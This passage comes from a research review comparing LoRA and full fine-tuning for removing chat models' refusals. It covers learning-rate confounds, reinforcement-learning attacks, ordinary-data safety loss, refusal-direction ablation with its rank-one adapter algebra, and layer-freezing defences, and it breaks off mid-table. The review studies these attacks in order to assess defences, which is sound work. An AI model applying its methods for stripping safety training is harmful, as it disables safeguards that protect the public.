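The same search shows that a comparison at one learning rate, or even at two rates in a sensible ratio, can favour either method. At the original rates, full fine-tuning led by about three points on the validation prompts. If Alderete and colleagues had instead used a rate of 0.0001 for both methods, which is half of LoRA's original rate and five times that of full fine-tuning, LoRA would have led with over 86% compared with 83.2%. At the best rate for each method, there was almost no difference.

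This carries over only partly to harmful fine-tuning, because the search covered only the encoder, while chat models are decoders that do far more than choose between two labels. Alderete and colleagues also used a variant of LoRA that divides the correction by the square root of the rank instead of the rank itself. With their settings, this made the correction four times as large, which may help explain why LoRA's initial learning rate was too high. Another experiment could easily set the rate too low. In a short training run, LoRA would then change the model too little, so it would remove fewer refusals and preserve more general ability, and a reader might mistake both effects for inherent properties of LoRA.

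### Other settings that change the verdict

The form of the training answers also affected the comparison. When Alderete and colleagues trained the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, without changing the learning rates, LoRA gained 4.0 points and full fine-tuning gained 1.3, reaching 82.7% and 82.6%. An irrelevant sentence of the same length did not help LoRA, so the gain did not come merely from training on more words. Harmful fine-tuning usually uses full answers, not one-word labels, so it resembles the version with reasons more than the versions where LoRA trailed, although complying with a request and explaining a classification are still very different tasks.

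Even the formatting of the test prompts can reverse a ranking. At the original learning rates, small changes to spacing and quotation marks barely affected full fine-tuning's lead on the encoder, but putting the prompts in capital letters increased it by 4.2 points. On the decoder, capital letters moved LoRA from 2.8 points behind full fine-tuning to 2.9 points ahead. TamperBench searches over prompt formats, which reduces the risk that a method does badly only because its training format did not suit it, but a different set of test requests could still give a different result.

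Choosing settings on the test data can also create apparent gains. In an early search, Alderete and colleagues raised LoRA's test score by 1.0 to 1.3 points by trying several learning rates. They calculated that picking the best rate on the test data could produce a gain of about one point by luck alone, so they moved the selection to separate prompts. TamperBench selects its settings on the same StrongREJECT score it reports. Both methods benefit from this, but it is another reason not to interpret a difference as small as 0.01.

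### Reconciling the results

In these experiments, most of the apparent differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning in removing refusals probably come from training settings. Batch size explains most of the gap that Qi and colleagues found on Alpaca, and the lower removal rates for LoRA in *SafeTuneBed* came from runs with different data and a more limited adapter. The two methods gave similar results when Qi and colleagues used the same harmful examples for both, and when TamperBench searched broadly over training settings.

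That explanation does not cover every result, because full fine-tuning can have a real advantage even in a fair comparison. Alderete and colleagues review earlier research in which parameter-efficient methods seemed to match full fine-tuning. When another group chose the settings on separate data and ran 10 to 20 seeds per method, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. They also discuss an experiment on Llama-2-7B in which LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining on large amounts of text.

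The code and mathematics tasks required models to improve at something difficult. Harmful fine-tuning mostly has to make a model use abilities it already has, which may be easier to do with LoRA. If someone wanted to teach a model new dangerous knowledge as well as remove its refusals, the code and mathematics results might be a better guide than TamperBench, and full fine-tuning could have a larger advantage.

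Single runs are another source of apparent conflict. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation in which experiments with one run per method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones. Most demonstrations of harmful fine-tuning consist of a few runs on a few models, so some disagreement is to be expected even if the two methods are equally effective.

Because LoRA is sensitive to its settings, someone who trains a model only once, with settings copied from elsewhere, may get a worse result from LoRA than from full fine-tuning. In the classifier experiment, ten of the 15 LoRA runs at the original learning rate did worse than the worst full fine-tuning run. But an attacker who can test the result can also try again, and each attempt takes less computation and far less memory with LoRA. By the operation counts that Thinking Machines gives for a 4096-wide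 matrix at rank 16, 40 full fine-tuning trials take as much computation as about 60 LoRA trials of the same length. For an attacker with limited hardware, this probably outweighs LoRA's greater need for tuning.

### Reinforcement learning

All of TamperBench's fine-tuning attacks are supervised, meaning they train a model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers because the model generates its own responses to a request. A separate program scores each response, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised learning and reinforcement learning for harmful fine-tuning on three models with matched computing budgets.

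Reinforcement learning was more effective than supervised training at making the models answer harmful requests, and the drop in performance on ordinary tasks was 25.2% smaller. Feng and colleagues also built a test of complex harmful tasks that require specialist knowledge and reasoning, on which the models trained with reinforcement learning did 50.1% better than the supervised ones. These are relative differences, so they do not translate directly into StrongREJECT points, but they suggest a larger effect than any TamperBench found between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

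The way reinforcement learning assigns credit helps explain when it works. In one common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model produces a group of responses to the same request, and each response receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose four responses receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are about −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last. If all four receive the same reward, the model has no difference to learn from, so the method depends on some variety in the responses. It also builds on answers that the model can already produce, which may be why it preserved more general ability than training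 on answers written by someone else.

Feng and colleagues matched the computing budget for each method, while TamperBench matched the number of trials. The first approach measures what an attacker can achieve with a given amount of computation, and the second measures how far each method can go with good settings. LoRA might do relatively better on the first measure because each of its training steps takes less computation. Reinforcement learning also changes the computation required, since the model has to generate many responses during training as well as process existing ones. TamperBench's near-tie between LoRA and full fine-tuning is strong evidence about supervised training on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it does not show how the two would compare under reinforcement learning.

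## Direct comparisons using ordinary training data

Many people who fine-tune a chat model want to teach it a task and keep its refusals. The evidence doesn't show that LoRA is safer for this than full fine-tuning, even though it trains far fewer parameters. Since Qi and colleagues' Alpaca experiment, two studies have compared the two methods on the same ordinary data, and LoRA weakened refusals more in both. Neither study rules out training settings as the cause, so they don't establish that full fine-tuning is safer either.

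### Two versions of LLaVA

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) examined LLaVA-v1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. It combines an image encoder with the chat model Vicuna, and its training fine-tunes Vicuna on conversations, many of them about images. The 7 and 13 billion parameter models each come in a fully fine-tuned version and a LoRA version, all trained on the same data. These models are now obsolete, but this is still one of the few comparisons of the two methods on ordinary data.

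Zong and colleagues sent the models text-only harmful requests and scored the responses by searching for stock refusal phrases. They used AdvBench, AdvBench with a short phrase added to push the model to agree, and 200 unsafe requests from XSTest, which tests whether a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar. They also ran Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, on LLaVA's training data. It flagged 247 examples as harmful, including sexual material and jailbreak prompts. They removed these examples and trained all four models again. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

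| Test and model size | Vicuna | Full | LoRA | Full, cleaned data | LoRA, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 7B | 3.3 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| AdvBench with added phrase, 7B | 69.4 | 78.3 | 82.3 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| XSTest, 7B | 9.5 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| AdvBench, 13B | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| AdvBench with added phrase, 13B | 49.8 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 63.5 | 63.3 |
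| XSTest, 13B | 5.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

With the original data, LoRA had a higher attack success rate than full fine-tuning in all six rows, by 2.3 to 8.5 points, but with the cleaned data it was higher in only three. On XSTest, however, the larger LoRA model gave nine more unsafe responses than the fully fine-tuned one before cleaning and eight more afterwards. Every cleaned model was still less safe than Vicuna, so the 247 flagged examples explain only part of the damage. Zong and colleagues point out that Llama Guard probably missed some harmful examples.

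### Whether LoRA absorbs harmful examples more easily

Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more effectively from small amounts of data than full fine-tuning, so a few harmful examples can overwrite more of the model's safety training with LoRA. In the cleaning experiment, removing the flagged examples lowered the attack success rate more for LoRA than for full fine-tuning in all six rows, which fits this explanation.

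Experiments on purely harmful data fit less well with the explanation that LoRA learns more easily from a few harmful examples. If it did, it should have removed more refusals than full fine-tuning in Qi and colleagues' 100-example runs and in TamperBench, but the two methods removed almost equal numbers in both. Neither experiment tests the explanation exactly, because LLaVA's harmful examples were scattered among many more ordinary conversations.

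The learning rate is another possible explanation. In the classifier experiments by Alderete and colleagues, LoRA was much more sensitive to it than full fine-tuning. If LLaVA's LoRA runs used a relatively high rate, each example, including the harmful ones, would have changed the model more, so removing the harmful examples would have helped LoRA more. The LLaVA results include only one model for each combination of method, size and dataset, so they cannot distinguish this effect from a general property of LoRA. In Qi and colleagues' Alpaca runs, unmatched settings produced most of LoRA's apparent disadvantage.

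### The HyperSafe baseline

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) measured how much safety ordinary fine-tuning removes before testing a defence they were developing. They used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on datasets for tasks such as science questions, mathematics, news classification and following general instructions. Before training, the models gave harmful responses to less than 5% of requests on each of three tests. After training, the average over 12 datasets was between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and test.

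The rates behind those averages differed greatly between training datasets. On AdvBench, Llama's harmful-response rate was 0.8% after training on news classification and 85.6% after training on OpenHermes, a collection of general instructions. The rates also depended on the test. After training on ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen gave harmful responses to 0.2% of AdvBench requests but to 33.7% of requests in HEx-PHI, the 330-request set from Qi and colleagues.

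Aliev and colleagues also fully fine-tuned Llama on four of the datasets. Average accuracy on the four tasks was almost the same, at 85.8% for LoRA and 85.7% for full fine-tuning, but the average harmful-response rate was 21.8% for LoRA and 14.6% for full fine-tuning. This appears to be the best evidence that LoRA is the riskier method, because it compares the two at nearly equal accuracy and on data with no obvious harmful content.

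However, the LoRA figures in this comparison differ from those Aliev and colleagues report for the same model and datasets in their main experiment. The table shows both sets of harmful-response rates, in percent.

| Training data | LoRA, main experiment | LoRA, comparison of methods | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 9.7 | 18.6 | 8.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.7 | 20.0 | 10.6 |
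| ARC | 41.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 37.7 | 40.0 | 31.4 |

For ARC, the two LoRA figures differ by 33 points, far more than the average gap of 7 points between the methods. If they come from separate training runs, chance can affect the result more than the choice of method does. If one of them is an error, it is unclear which. LoRA is higher than full fine-tuning in all four rows with either set of figures, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Aliev and colleagues also list their training settings for LoRA but not for full fine-tuning, so readers can't check whether the comparison treated the two methods equally.

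### When incoherent answers count as harmful

All four datasets in that comparison train the model to give short, fixed answers, such as "yes" or the letter of the correct option. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found that this kind of training can make safety scores misleading (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). They trained four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on five ordinary datasets, using four combinations of rank and target matrices. After each of five passes through the data, they measured the models' task accuracy and responses to 1,840 unsafe requests.

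Results for Qwen3-4B varied widely with the training dataset. Llama Guard rated 27% of the model's responses as harmful before training, compared with 5% for the most accurate version trained on BoolQ and 49% for the most accurate version trained on ARC. But when Vishnubhotla and colleagues read responses from ARC-trained models, they found that many were a single letter, as if the request had been a multiple-choice question. Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, so it counted a loss of conversational ability as a loss of safety.

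The same problem may have affected the HyperSafe comparison. If LoRA made Llama more likely than full fine-tuning did to answer every prompt with a letter, LoRA's measured harmful-response rate could be higher even if its responses were no more harmful. Aliev and colleagues used a different classifier, so the same error may not have occurred. The error is also unlikely to explain the 85.6% rate after training on OpenHermes, which teaches free-form answers.

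The choice of test or judge can reverse the measured effect. Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made Llama-3.1-8B safer on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. When the smallest Llama model was trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard rated fewer responses as harmful after the fifth pass through the data than after the first, while another judge found that the model complied with more requests. The two judges measure different things, because a model can comply with a request without giving harmful help.

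Harmfulness also changed during training, generally rising during the first one or two passes and then falling, while task accuracy kept improving. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe on average as they had been at the start, apart from swings that came with incoherent answers. If LoRA and full fine-tuning learn at different speeds, testing both after one pass could measure one near its peak harmfulness and the other after its peak. Comparing them at equal accuracy reduces this problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether it follows the same pattern.

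### LoRA compared with other parameter-efficient methods

The largest study of ordinary fine-tuning and safety is often relevant to LoRA users, but it included no fully fine-tuned models, so it cannot show whether LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning. Taraghi and colleagues compared LoRA with three other PEFT methods: IA³, which rescales signals inside the model, and Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which learn artificial tokens to add to the prompt. They trained Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B chat models on two sets of ordinary conversations. Of the 264 resulting models, they excluded 10 that failed to run properly and 19 whose conversational ability had collapsed, leaving 235. Excluding these models reduces the risk of mistaking incoherence for harmfulness.

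Safety here means the percentage of responses to the HEx-PHI requests that Llama Guard 2 rated as safe. On average, it fell by 2.6 points after fine-tuning, which was not statistically significant. The methods differed more clearly:

- **IA³** produced a small but significant improvement and the most consistent results.
- **LoRA** also tended to improve safety, but the change narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). It was significantly safer than P-Tuning but not than Prompt-Tuning.
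- **Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning** both made the models significantly less safe.

The prompt-based methods weakened refusals the most, even though they leave all of the model's weights unchanged. Training fewer parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its refusals.

Much of LoRA's average improvement in safety may come from Mistral, which had little safety training to lose. Before training, Mistral gave safe responses only 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Llama, so it had far more room to improve. LoRA and IA³ often did improve it, while Qwen and Gemma stayed near their starting points with these two methods. Across all four methods, Gemma was the only model whose safety declined significantly overall, and its average safety fell in all 11 categories of harmful request.

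Taraghi and colleagues also checked whether their conclusions depended on the settings. In a smaller experiment, LoRA improved average safety by 4.9 points at rank 4, 6.1 at rank 8 and 7.1 at rank 16, with no significant difference between ranks, so larger adapters did not make the models less safe. The effect of P-Tuning varied far more, lowering safety by 15.3 points with 20 artificial tokens but raising it by 2.3 points with 50. The finding that LoRA is safer than P-Tuning therefore holds for the most common settings but may not hold for others. Scoring 19,800 responses with GPT-4.1 as a second judge produced the same ranking of methods as Llama Guard 2, so the differences are less likely to come from one classifier's mistakes.

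Taraghi and colleagues trained another 96 models on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions, and average safety fell significantly. The drop was not significantly different from that of matching models trained on conversations. LoRA and IA³ again stayed closer to the original models than the prompt-based methods did.

Two studies applied LoRA to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on HEx-PHI, with very different results. Taraghi and colleagues found that Llama was the most stable of their four models. Aliev and colleagues found that its harmful-response rate rose from 4% to 34% after training on Alpaca, 49% after Dolly and 62% after OpenHermes. Aliev and colleagues used a rank four times as high, different data, a different judge and, compared with most of Taraghi and colleagues' runs, a learning rate ten times as high. Taraghi and colleagues found no consistent effect when they raised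 the learning rate even further, so the data may be the more important difference. The use of LoRA is, by itself, a poor guide to how safe the resulting model is.

### Which ordinary examples do the damage

Two studies from 2026 try to explain why some harmless training data weakens refusals much more than other data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during training. They first trained a copy of the model on harmful data and recorded the direction in which its weights had moved. They then measured how far ordinary training moved the original model in that direction:

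drift at step t = (θₜ − θ₀) · v

Here θ₀ is the list of the model's original weights, θₜ is the same list after t training steps, and v is the harmful direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product is large when the weights have moved far in that direction, and zero when they have moved only at right angles to it.

When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, the model's safety score at first fell only from about 5 to 4 as the drift rose from 0 to about 6. The drift then rose more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. A customer who tested the model early in training could have concluded that the data was harmless.

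This pattern conflicts with the results of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, whose models generally became safer again in later passes. The two groups used different datasets and measures of safety, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A customer therefore cannot rely on either stopping early or training longer to protect refusals.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also gave each training example a risk score, based on whether a single training step on it would move the model more towards the harmful direction or towards a direction linked to safety training. They report that scores calculated using LoRA also work for full fine-tuning. If so, many of the same examples are risky under both methods, and switching methods would not make them safe. One method could still reduce safety more than the other.

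*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more intuitive explanation. A chat model sometimes refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Training the model on ordinary, helpful answers to such requests teaches it to answer them, and it can then start answering harmful requests too. This happened only when the original model had a strong tendency to refuse the training requests and could not learn a rule that applied to those requests alone.

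Wang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets that had identical answers but differed in how often the original model refused the requests. As the refusal rate rose from 6% to 88%, the average harmfulness of the trained model's responses to AdvBench rose from 1.07 to 2.03, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. The experiment used a single random seed, and it used LoRA without a full fine-tuning comparison. Training on ordinary, cleaned Alpaca data hardly affected three models, which scored between 1.00 and 1.13 on the same test. Training on openly harmful data gave scores above 4.5.

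Llama Guard flagged none of the damaging examples in Wang, Hu and colleagues' main dataset, because their content is harmless. Such examples may also help explain why the LLaVA models remained less safe than Vicuna after Zong and colleagues removed everything Llama Guard flagged.

### What a customer can infer from the method

A customer with good intentions has no sound safety reason to choose or avoid LoRA, and cost and task performance are better grounds for the decision. The direct comparisons suggest that LoRA is somewhat riskier, but a different learning rate, batch size, judge or training run could produce differences of that size. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning also weakened refusals in TamperBench's trials on book text.

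The starting model and the data are more informative. A model with weak refusals before fine-tuning has little refusal behavior to lose. A customer can run the training requests through the original model and count how many it refuses. Medical or computer-security data may include many legitimate requests that sound dangerous, so it could carry more risk than questions about a company's products, even if every example passes a content filter. Wang, Hu and colleagues' results support counting refusals in this way for deliberately constructed data, but nobody has yet shown how well the count predicts damage from a typical customer's dataset.

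The customer still has to test the finished model with the same requests and judge used for the original, and read some responses to catch incoherent answers. A small test will miss modest changes. With 330 requests and a harmful-response rate of around 20%, two equally safe models can differ by about six percentage points by chance. That is nearly as large as the average gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the HyperSafe comparison.

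## Why a small update can be enough

LoRA can remove a model's refusals while training less than 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, probably because the model already has the knowledge it needs for a harmful answer and only has to learn to give it. Research on the internals of chat models supports this explanation. It shows that refusals depend heavily on a few directions in the model's activations and on the first few words of a response, so a small change can disrupt them. Researchers know less about what LoRA changes during harmful fine-tuning, and most experiments comparing how LoRA and full fine-tuning learn did not test refusals.

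### The refusal direction

A chat model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction in that space can correspond to a property of the text, such as its sentiment.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusals in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this at different layers and token positions, then kept the direction that controlled refusals best while changing little else. To remove the direction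 from the model's activations, they computed

x' = x − u(uᵀx)

Here x is the list of activations, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and uᵀx measures how far x extends along u. When the researchers removed the direction, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. When the researchers added it instead, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

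The effect varied between models. On 159 harmful requests, removing the direction raised the attack success rate of three Qwen models from under 10% to between 78% and 84%. For three Llama-2 models, the rate reached 61% to 80% without the default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but only 4% to 23% with it. Anyone who holds the weights can leave the prompt out, but the difference suggests that Llama-2's refusals did not depend on this direction alone.

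General ability hardly changed. In the largest model from each of the five families, accuracy on MMLU moved by at most 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models.

These models are now old, and Arditi and colleagues presented their result as proof that such a direction exists. They did not claim to know what it represents, and it might be harm or danger instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, reviews two studies from 2025 that complicate this result. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained.

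*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions were clearly different, but steering a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing a direction also left other components of refusal in place, so a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal in general. This matters less for LoRA, because a rank-16 adapter can change several directions in every matrix it modifies.

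### The rank-one algebra

Removing a direction from a matrix's output is a change that LoRA can represent at the lowest possible rank. Take a matrix W that receives an input x and adds its output Wx to the residual stream. The part of the output that lies along u is u(uᵀWx), and subtracting it leaves

Wx − u(uᵀWx) = (I − uuᵀ)Wx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any input unchanged. This holds for every input, so replacing the matrix itself has the same effect:

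W' = (I − uuᵀ)W = W − u(uᵀW)

Since u is a column and uᵀW is a row, their product is a matrix in which every row is a multiple of uᵀW, so its rank is at most 1. A rank-1 adapter adds αBA, where B is a column and A is a row. Setting B = −u and A = (uᵀW)/α gives exactly the change above.

For example, let u be the column (0.6, 0.8), and let W have rows (5, 0) and (0, 5). Then uᵀW is the row (3, 4), and u(uᵀW) has rows (1.8, 2.4) and (2.4, 3.2). Subtracting u(uᵀW) from W gives a matrix with rows (3.2, −2.4) and (−2.4, 1.8). All four entries have changed, and the new matrix has no output along u, since 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0 and 0.6 × (−2.4) + 0.8 × 1.8 = 0. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the same kind of change can be described with 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% of the number of weights in the matrix.

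Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from a whole model by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Each edit has rank 1, so an adapter that covers all of those matrices can hold all of the edits. Adapters usually leave out the embedding matrix, which gives each token its initial activations, so an ordinary adapter could hold most of the edits but not all of them.

The algebra shows that a small adapter can represent this change, but not that training will find it. Harmful fine-tuning lowers the loss on example answers, and u does not appear in that loss. The best available measurements suggest that training finds a low-rank change, but not the rank-1 edit. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, examined rank-16 adapters that had removed nearly all refusals from Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the change to each matrix was spread over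 the equivalent of about 4.6 directions, and the two strongest accounted for about 60% of its squared size.

### Weights that matter for safety

Refusals may also depend on a small share of a model's weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei and colleagues scored how much each weight mattered for answering harmful requests safely and, separately, for ordinary tasks. They then selected weights that ranked high for safety but not for ordinary tasks. They also made a similar selection among ranks, the independent directions within a matrix.

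Wei and colleagues report that the resulting regions made up only about 3% of the parameters, or about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing them made the models much less safe but had little effect on ordinary performance, which helps explain how a model can stop refusing harmful requests without losing its abilities.

The 3% figure is not the minimum an attacker has to train. LoRA can alter every entry of a matrix, so even a rank-1 adapter can reach all of the safety-critical weights, though it does not need to change them. When Wei and colleagues limited how much fine-tuning could change the safety-critical regions, cheap fine-tuning still removed the models' safety behaviour. Their method identifies weights whose removal is enough to break refusals, but training can also break refusals by changing other weights.

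### The first words of a response

A model generates its response one token at a time, so the opening strongly affects what follows. After "I cannot", even a model with no safety training will usually continue with a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma and found that safety training had mostly affected the first few tokens of the response, which they called shallow alignment.

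Safety training that mainly affects how a response opens would be easy to undo. Suppose, for illustration, that a model begins its response to a harmful request by agreeing only 0.1% of the time, but goes on to answer fully in 90% of those cases. It then fully answers 0.09% of harmful requests. If fine-tuning raises the chance of an agreeable opening to 90%, the model fully answers 81% of them, even though it is no more likely to continue after agreeing.

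Training would also tend to change the opening of an answer first, because a safety-trained model gives the opening tokens of a compliant answer the lowest probability, so they start with the highest loss. The loss for one token is −log P, which is 6.9 when the model gives the target token a probability of 0.001 and 0.1 when it gives a probability of 0.9. Qi, Panda and colleagues used the same reasoning to build a defence, a fine-tuning loss that limits how much the probabilities of the early tokens change. They also noted that the depth of safety training may have dimensions other than token position.

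Safety training can avoid shallow alignment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models on safety data in a staged order and measured how strongly this suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Total suppression was about three times as large as with standard preference training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also became more robust to prefilling, in which an attacker writes the first words of the response. However, fine-tuning can change how a model treats later tokens, which prefilling cannot do, so a model that resists prefilling may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning.

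Models also retain internal signals of harmfulness well beyond the opening of a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of a model's turn into the middle of a response. A simple linear classifier could use the activations at those tokens to separate harmful responses from harmless ones, and it did so better as the responses grew longer. A model can therefore continue writing a harmful text while its activations carry a strong signal that the text is harmful.

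### What 100 harmful examples change inside a model

These three findings each seem to give a defender something to protect, whether a direction, a set of weights or the opening tokens. Lee and colleagues tested a similar idea with layers. They used LoRA to train six models from four families on 5 to 100 harmful examples, found the layers where refusals had broken down, and then tried to protect them.

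Harmful fine-tuning disrupted refusals, but the altered models still represented harmful and harmless prompts differently. A linear classifier fitted to the original model's activations also worked on theirs. In models trained on 100 examples, it scored between 0.75 and 0.995 at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, base models with no safety training separated the prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions, so most of the difference probably comes from pretraining and is weak evidence about whether safety training has survived.

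Lee and colleagues ran the original and altered models on the same text to locate the breakdown. They replaced the altered model's activations at one layer with those from the original and let the altered model continue from there. If refusals returned, the later layers could still produce them given the right input. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing activations at layer 12 barely raised the refusal rate, but replacing them at layer 15 raised it to between 77% and 91%. The other models showed similar jumps at depths ranging from about halfway through the network in OLMo-2-7B to about four-fifths of the way through in Yi-1.5-9B.

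The researchers then froze every layer up to about this point and repeated the training. The table gives the results after training on 100 harmful examples, as ranges over three runs. "Harmful responses" means the share of responses that Llama Guard rated as unsafe. The original models refused 91% to 100% of the requests.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals, layers frozen | Harmful responses, nothing frozen | Harmful responses, layers frozen |
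|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Freezing the layers reduced the share of harmful responses, substantially in some of the six models, but did not preserve refusals in any of them. Many of the remaining responses commented fluently on the request, often with a legal or ethical warning, without refusing in the usual words or giving any help. A test that only searched for refusal phrases would have missed this partial success.

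The damage had moved to the layers that training could still change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the point at which putting back the original activations restored refusals shifted from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. In the other models, it shifted to between two and nine layers above the frozen ones. When Lee and colleagues froze only Llama's first six layers, the point stayed at layer 15. This point is therefore where one training run broke refusals, and a run that can change fewer layers can break them elsewhere. In four of the six models, training only the last one or two layers cut the refusal rate to 13% or less.

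Full fine-tuning gave a similar result. With the same 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B frozen, it reduced refusals to between 0% and 1%, but the share of harmful responses was somewhat lower than with LoRA, at 67% to 85%. In four older models, Lee and colleagues also froze layers that earlier researchers had identified as important for safety. After full fine-tuning on harmful data, those models refused at most 19% of requests.

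Freezing worked better against small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, it kept Llama's refusal rate between 91% and 96%, compared with 5% or less when nothing was frozen. It still worked with ten examples but failed with 25. When 5% of the examples in a mixed training set of 100 were harmful, Llama refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned its ordinary task. At 15%, the refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%. A vendor might use freezing to protect customers whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but an attacker can get around it by adding more.

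Lee and colleagues also tried to repair altered models by removing the strongest directions from the change in each matrix. Removing the top two restored refusal rates of 76% to 100% in four models, but only after short training runs that changed only the attention matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, also adapting the feed-forward matrices reduced the repaired refusal rate from 99% of its original level to 74%, and longer training reduced it to 35%. When the researchers spread the change across all the directions the adapter allowed, the repair did nothing. Low rank reduces the computing resources that harmful fine-tuning needs, but it doesn't guarantee that a defender can find and undo a few responsible directions.

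On Llama-3.1-8B, writing only the original model's refusal direction back into the damaged layers recovered few refusals, whereas restoring all the activations worked. So LoRA did more to this model than remove the refusal direction, even though removing that direction alone would also have made it comply. All of these results come from at most 100 examples from one source of harmful data, and Llama is the only model for which the researchers mapped in detail how the damage moves.

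### Using LoRA to add refusals

A small adapter can remove refusals, and two studies from 2025 found that it can also add them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but lowered their scores in mathematics, science and coding. LoRA made them about as safe and largely preserved those scores.

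Rank-1 LoRA was enough to achieve the best balance between safety and reasoning. Changing only 16 middle layers was often enough too, while changing early or late layers worked less well. Full fine-tuning made far more complex changes. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this complexity using stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths of all the directions in a change, divided by the squared strength of the strongest direction. The stable rank of the full fine-tuning changes was between about 40 and 100 in most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model. Teaching refusals evidently did not require such complex changes, since a rank-1 change could also teach them.

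In the paper's simplified mathematical model, if the rank is higher than the new task needs, the loss of old abilities grows in proportion to the excess rank divided by the number of dimensions those abilities occupy. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the existing ability is complex. In the paper's tests, LoRA's advantage disappeared when the starting model was an ordinary chat model instead of a reasoning model.

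In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a clear advantage for LoRA on ordinary chat models. They trained three such models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on one set of jailbreaks and the percentage accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Jailbreaks: original | Full | LoRA | MMLU: original | Full | LoRA |
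|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
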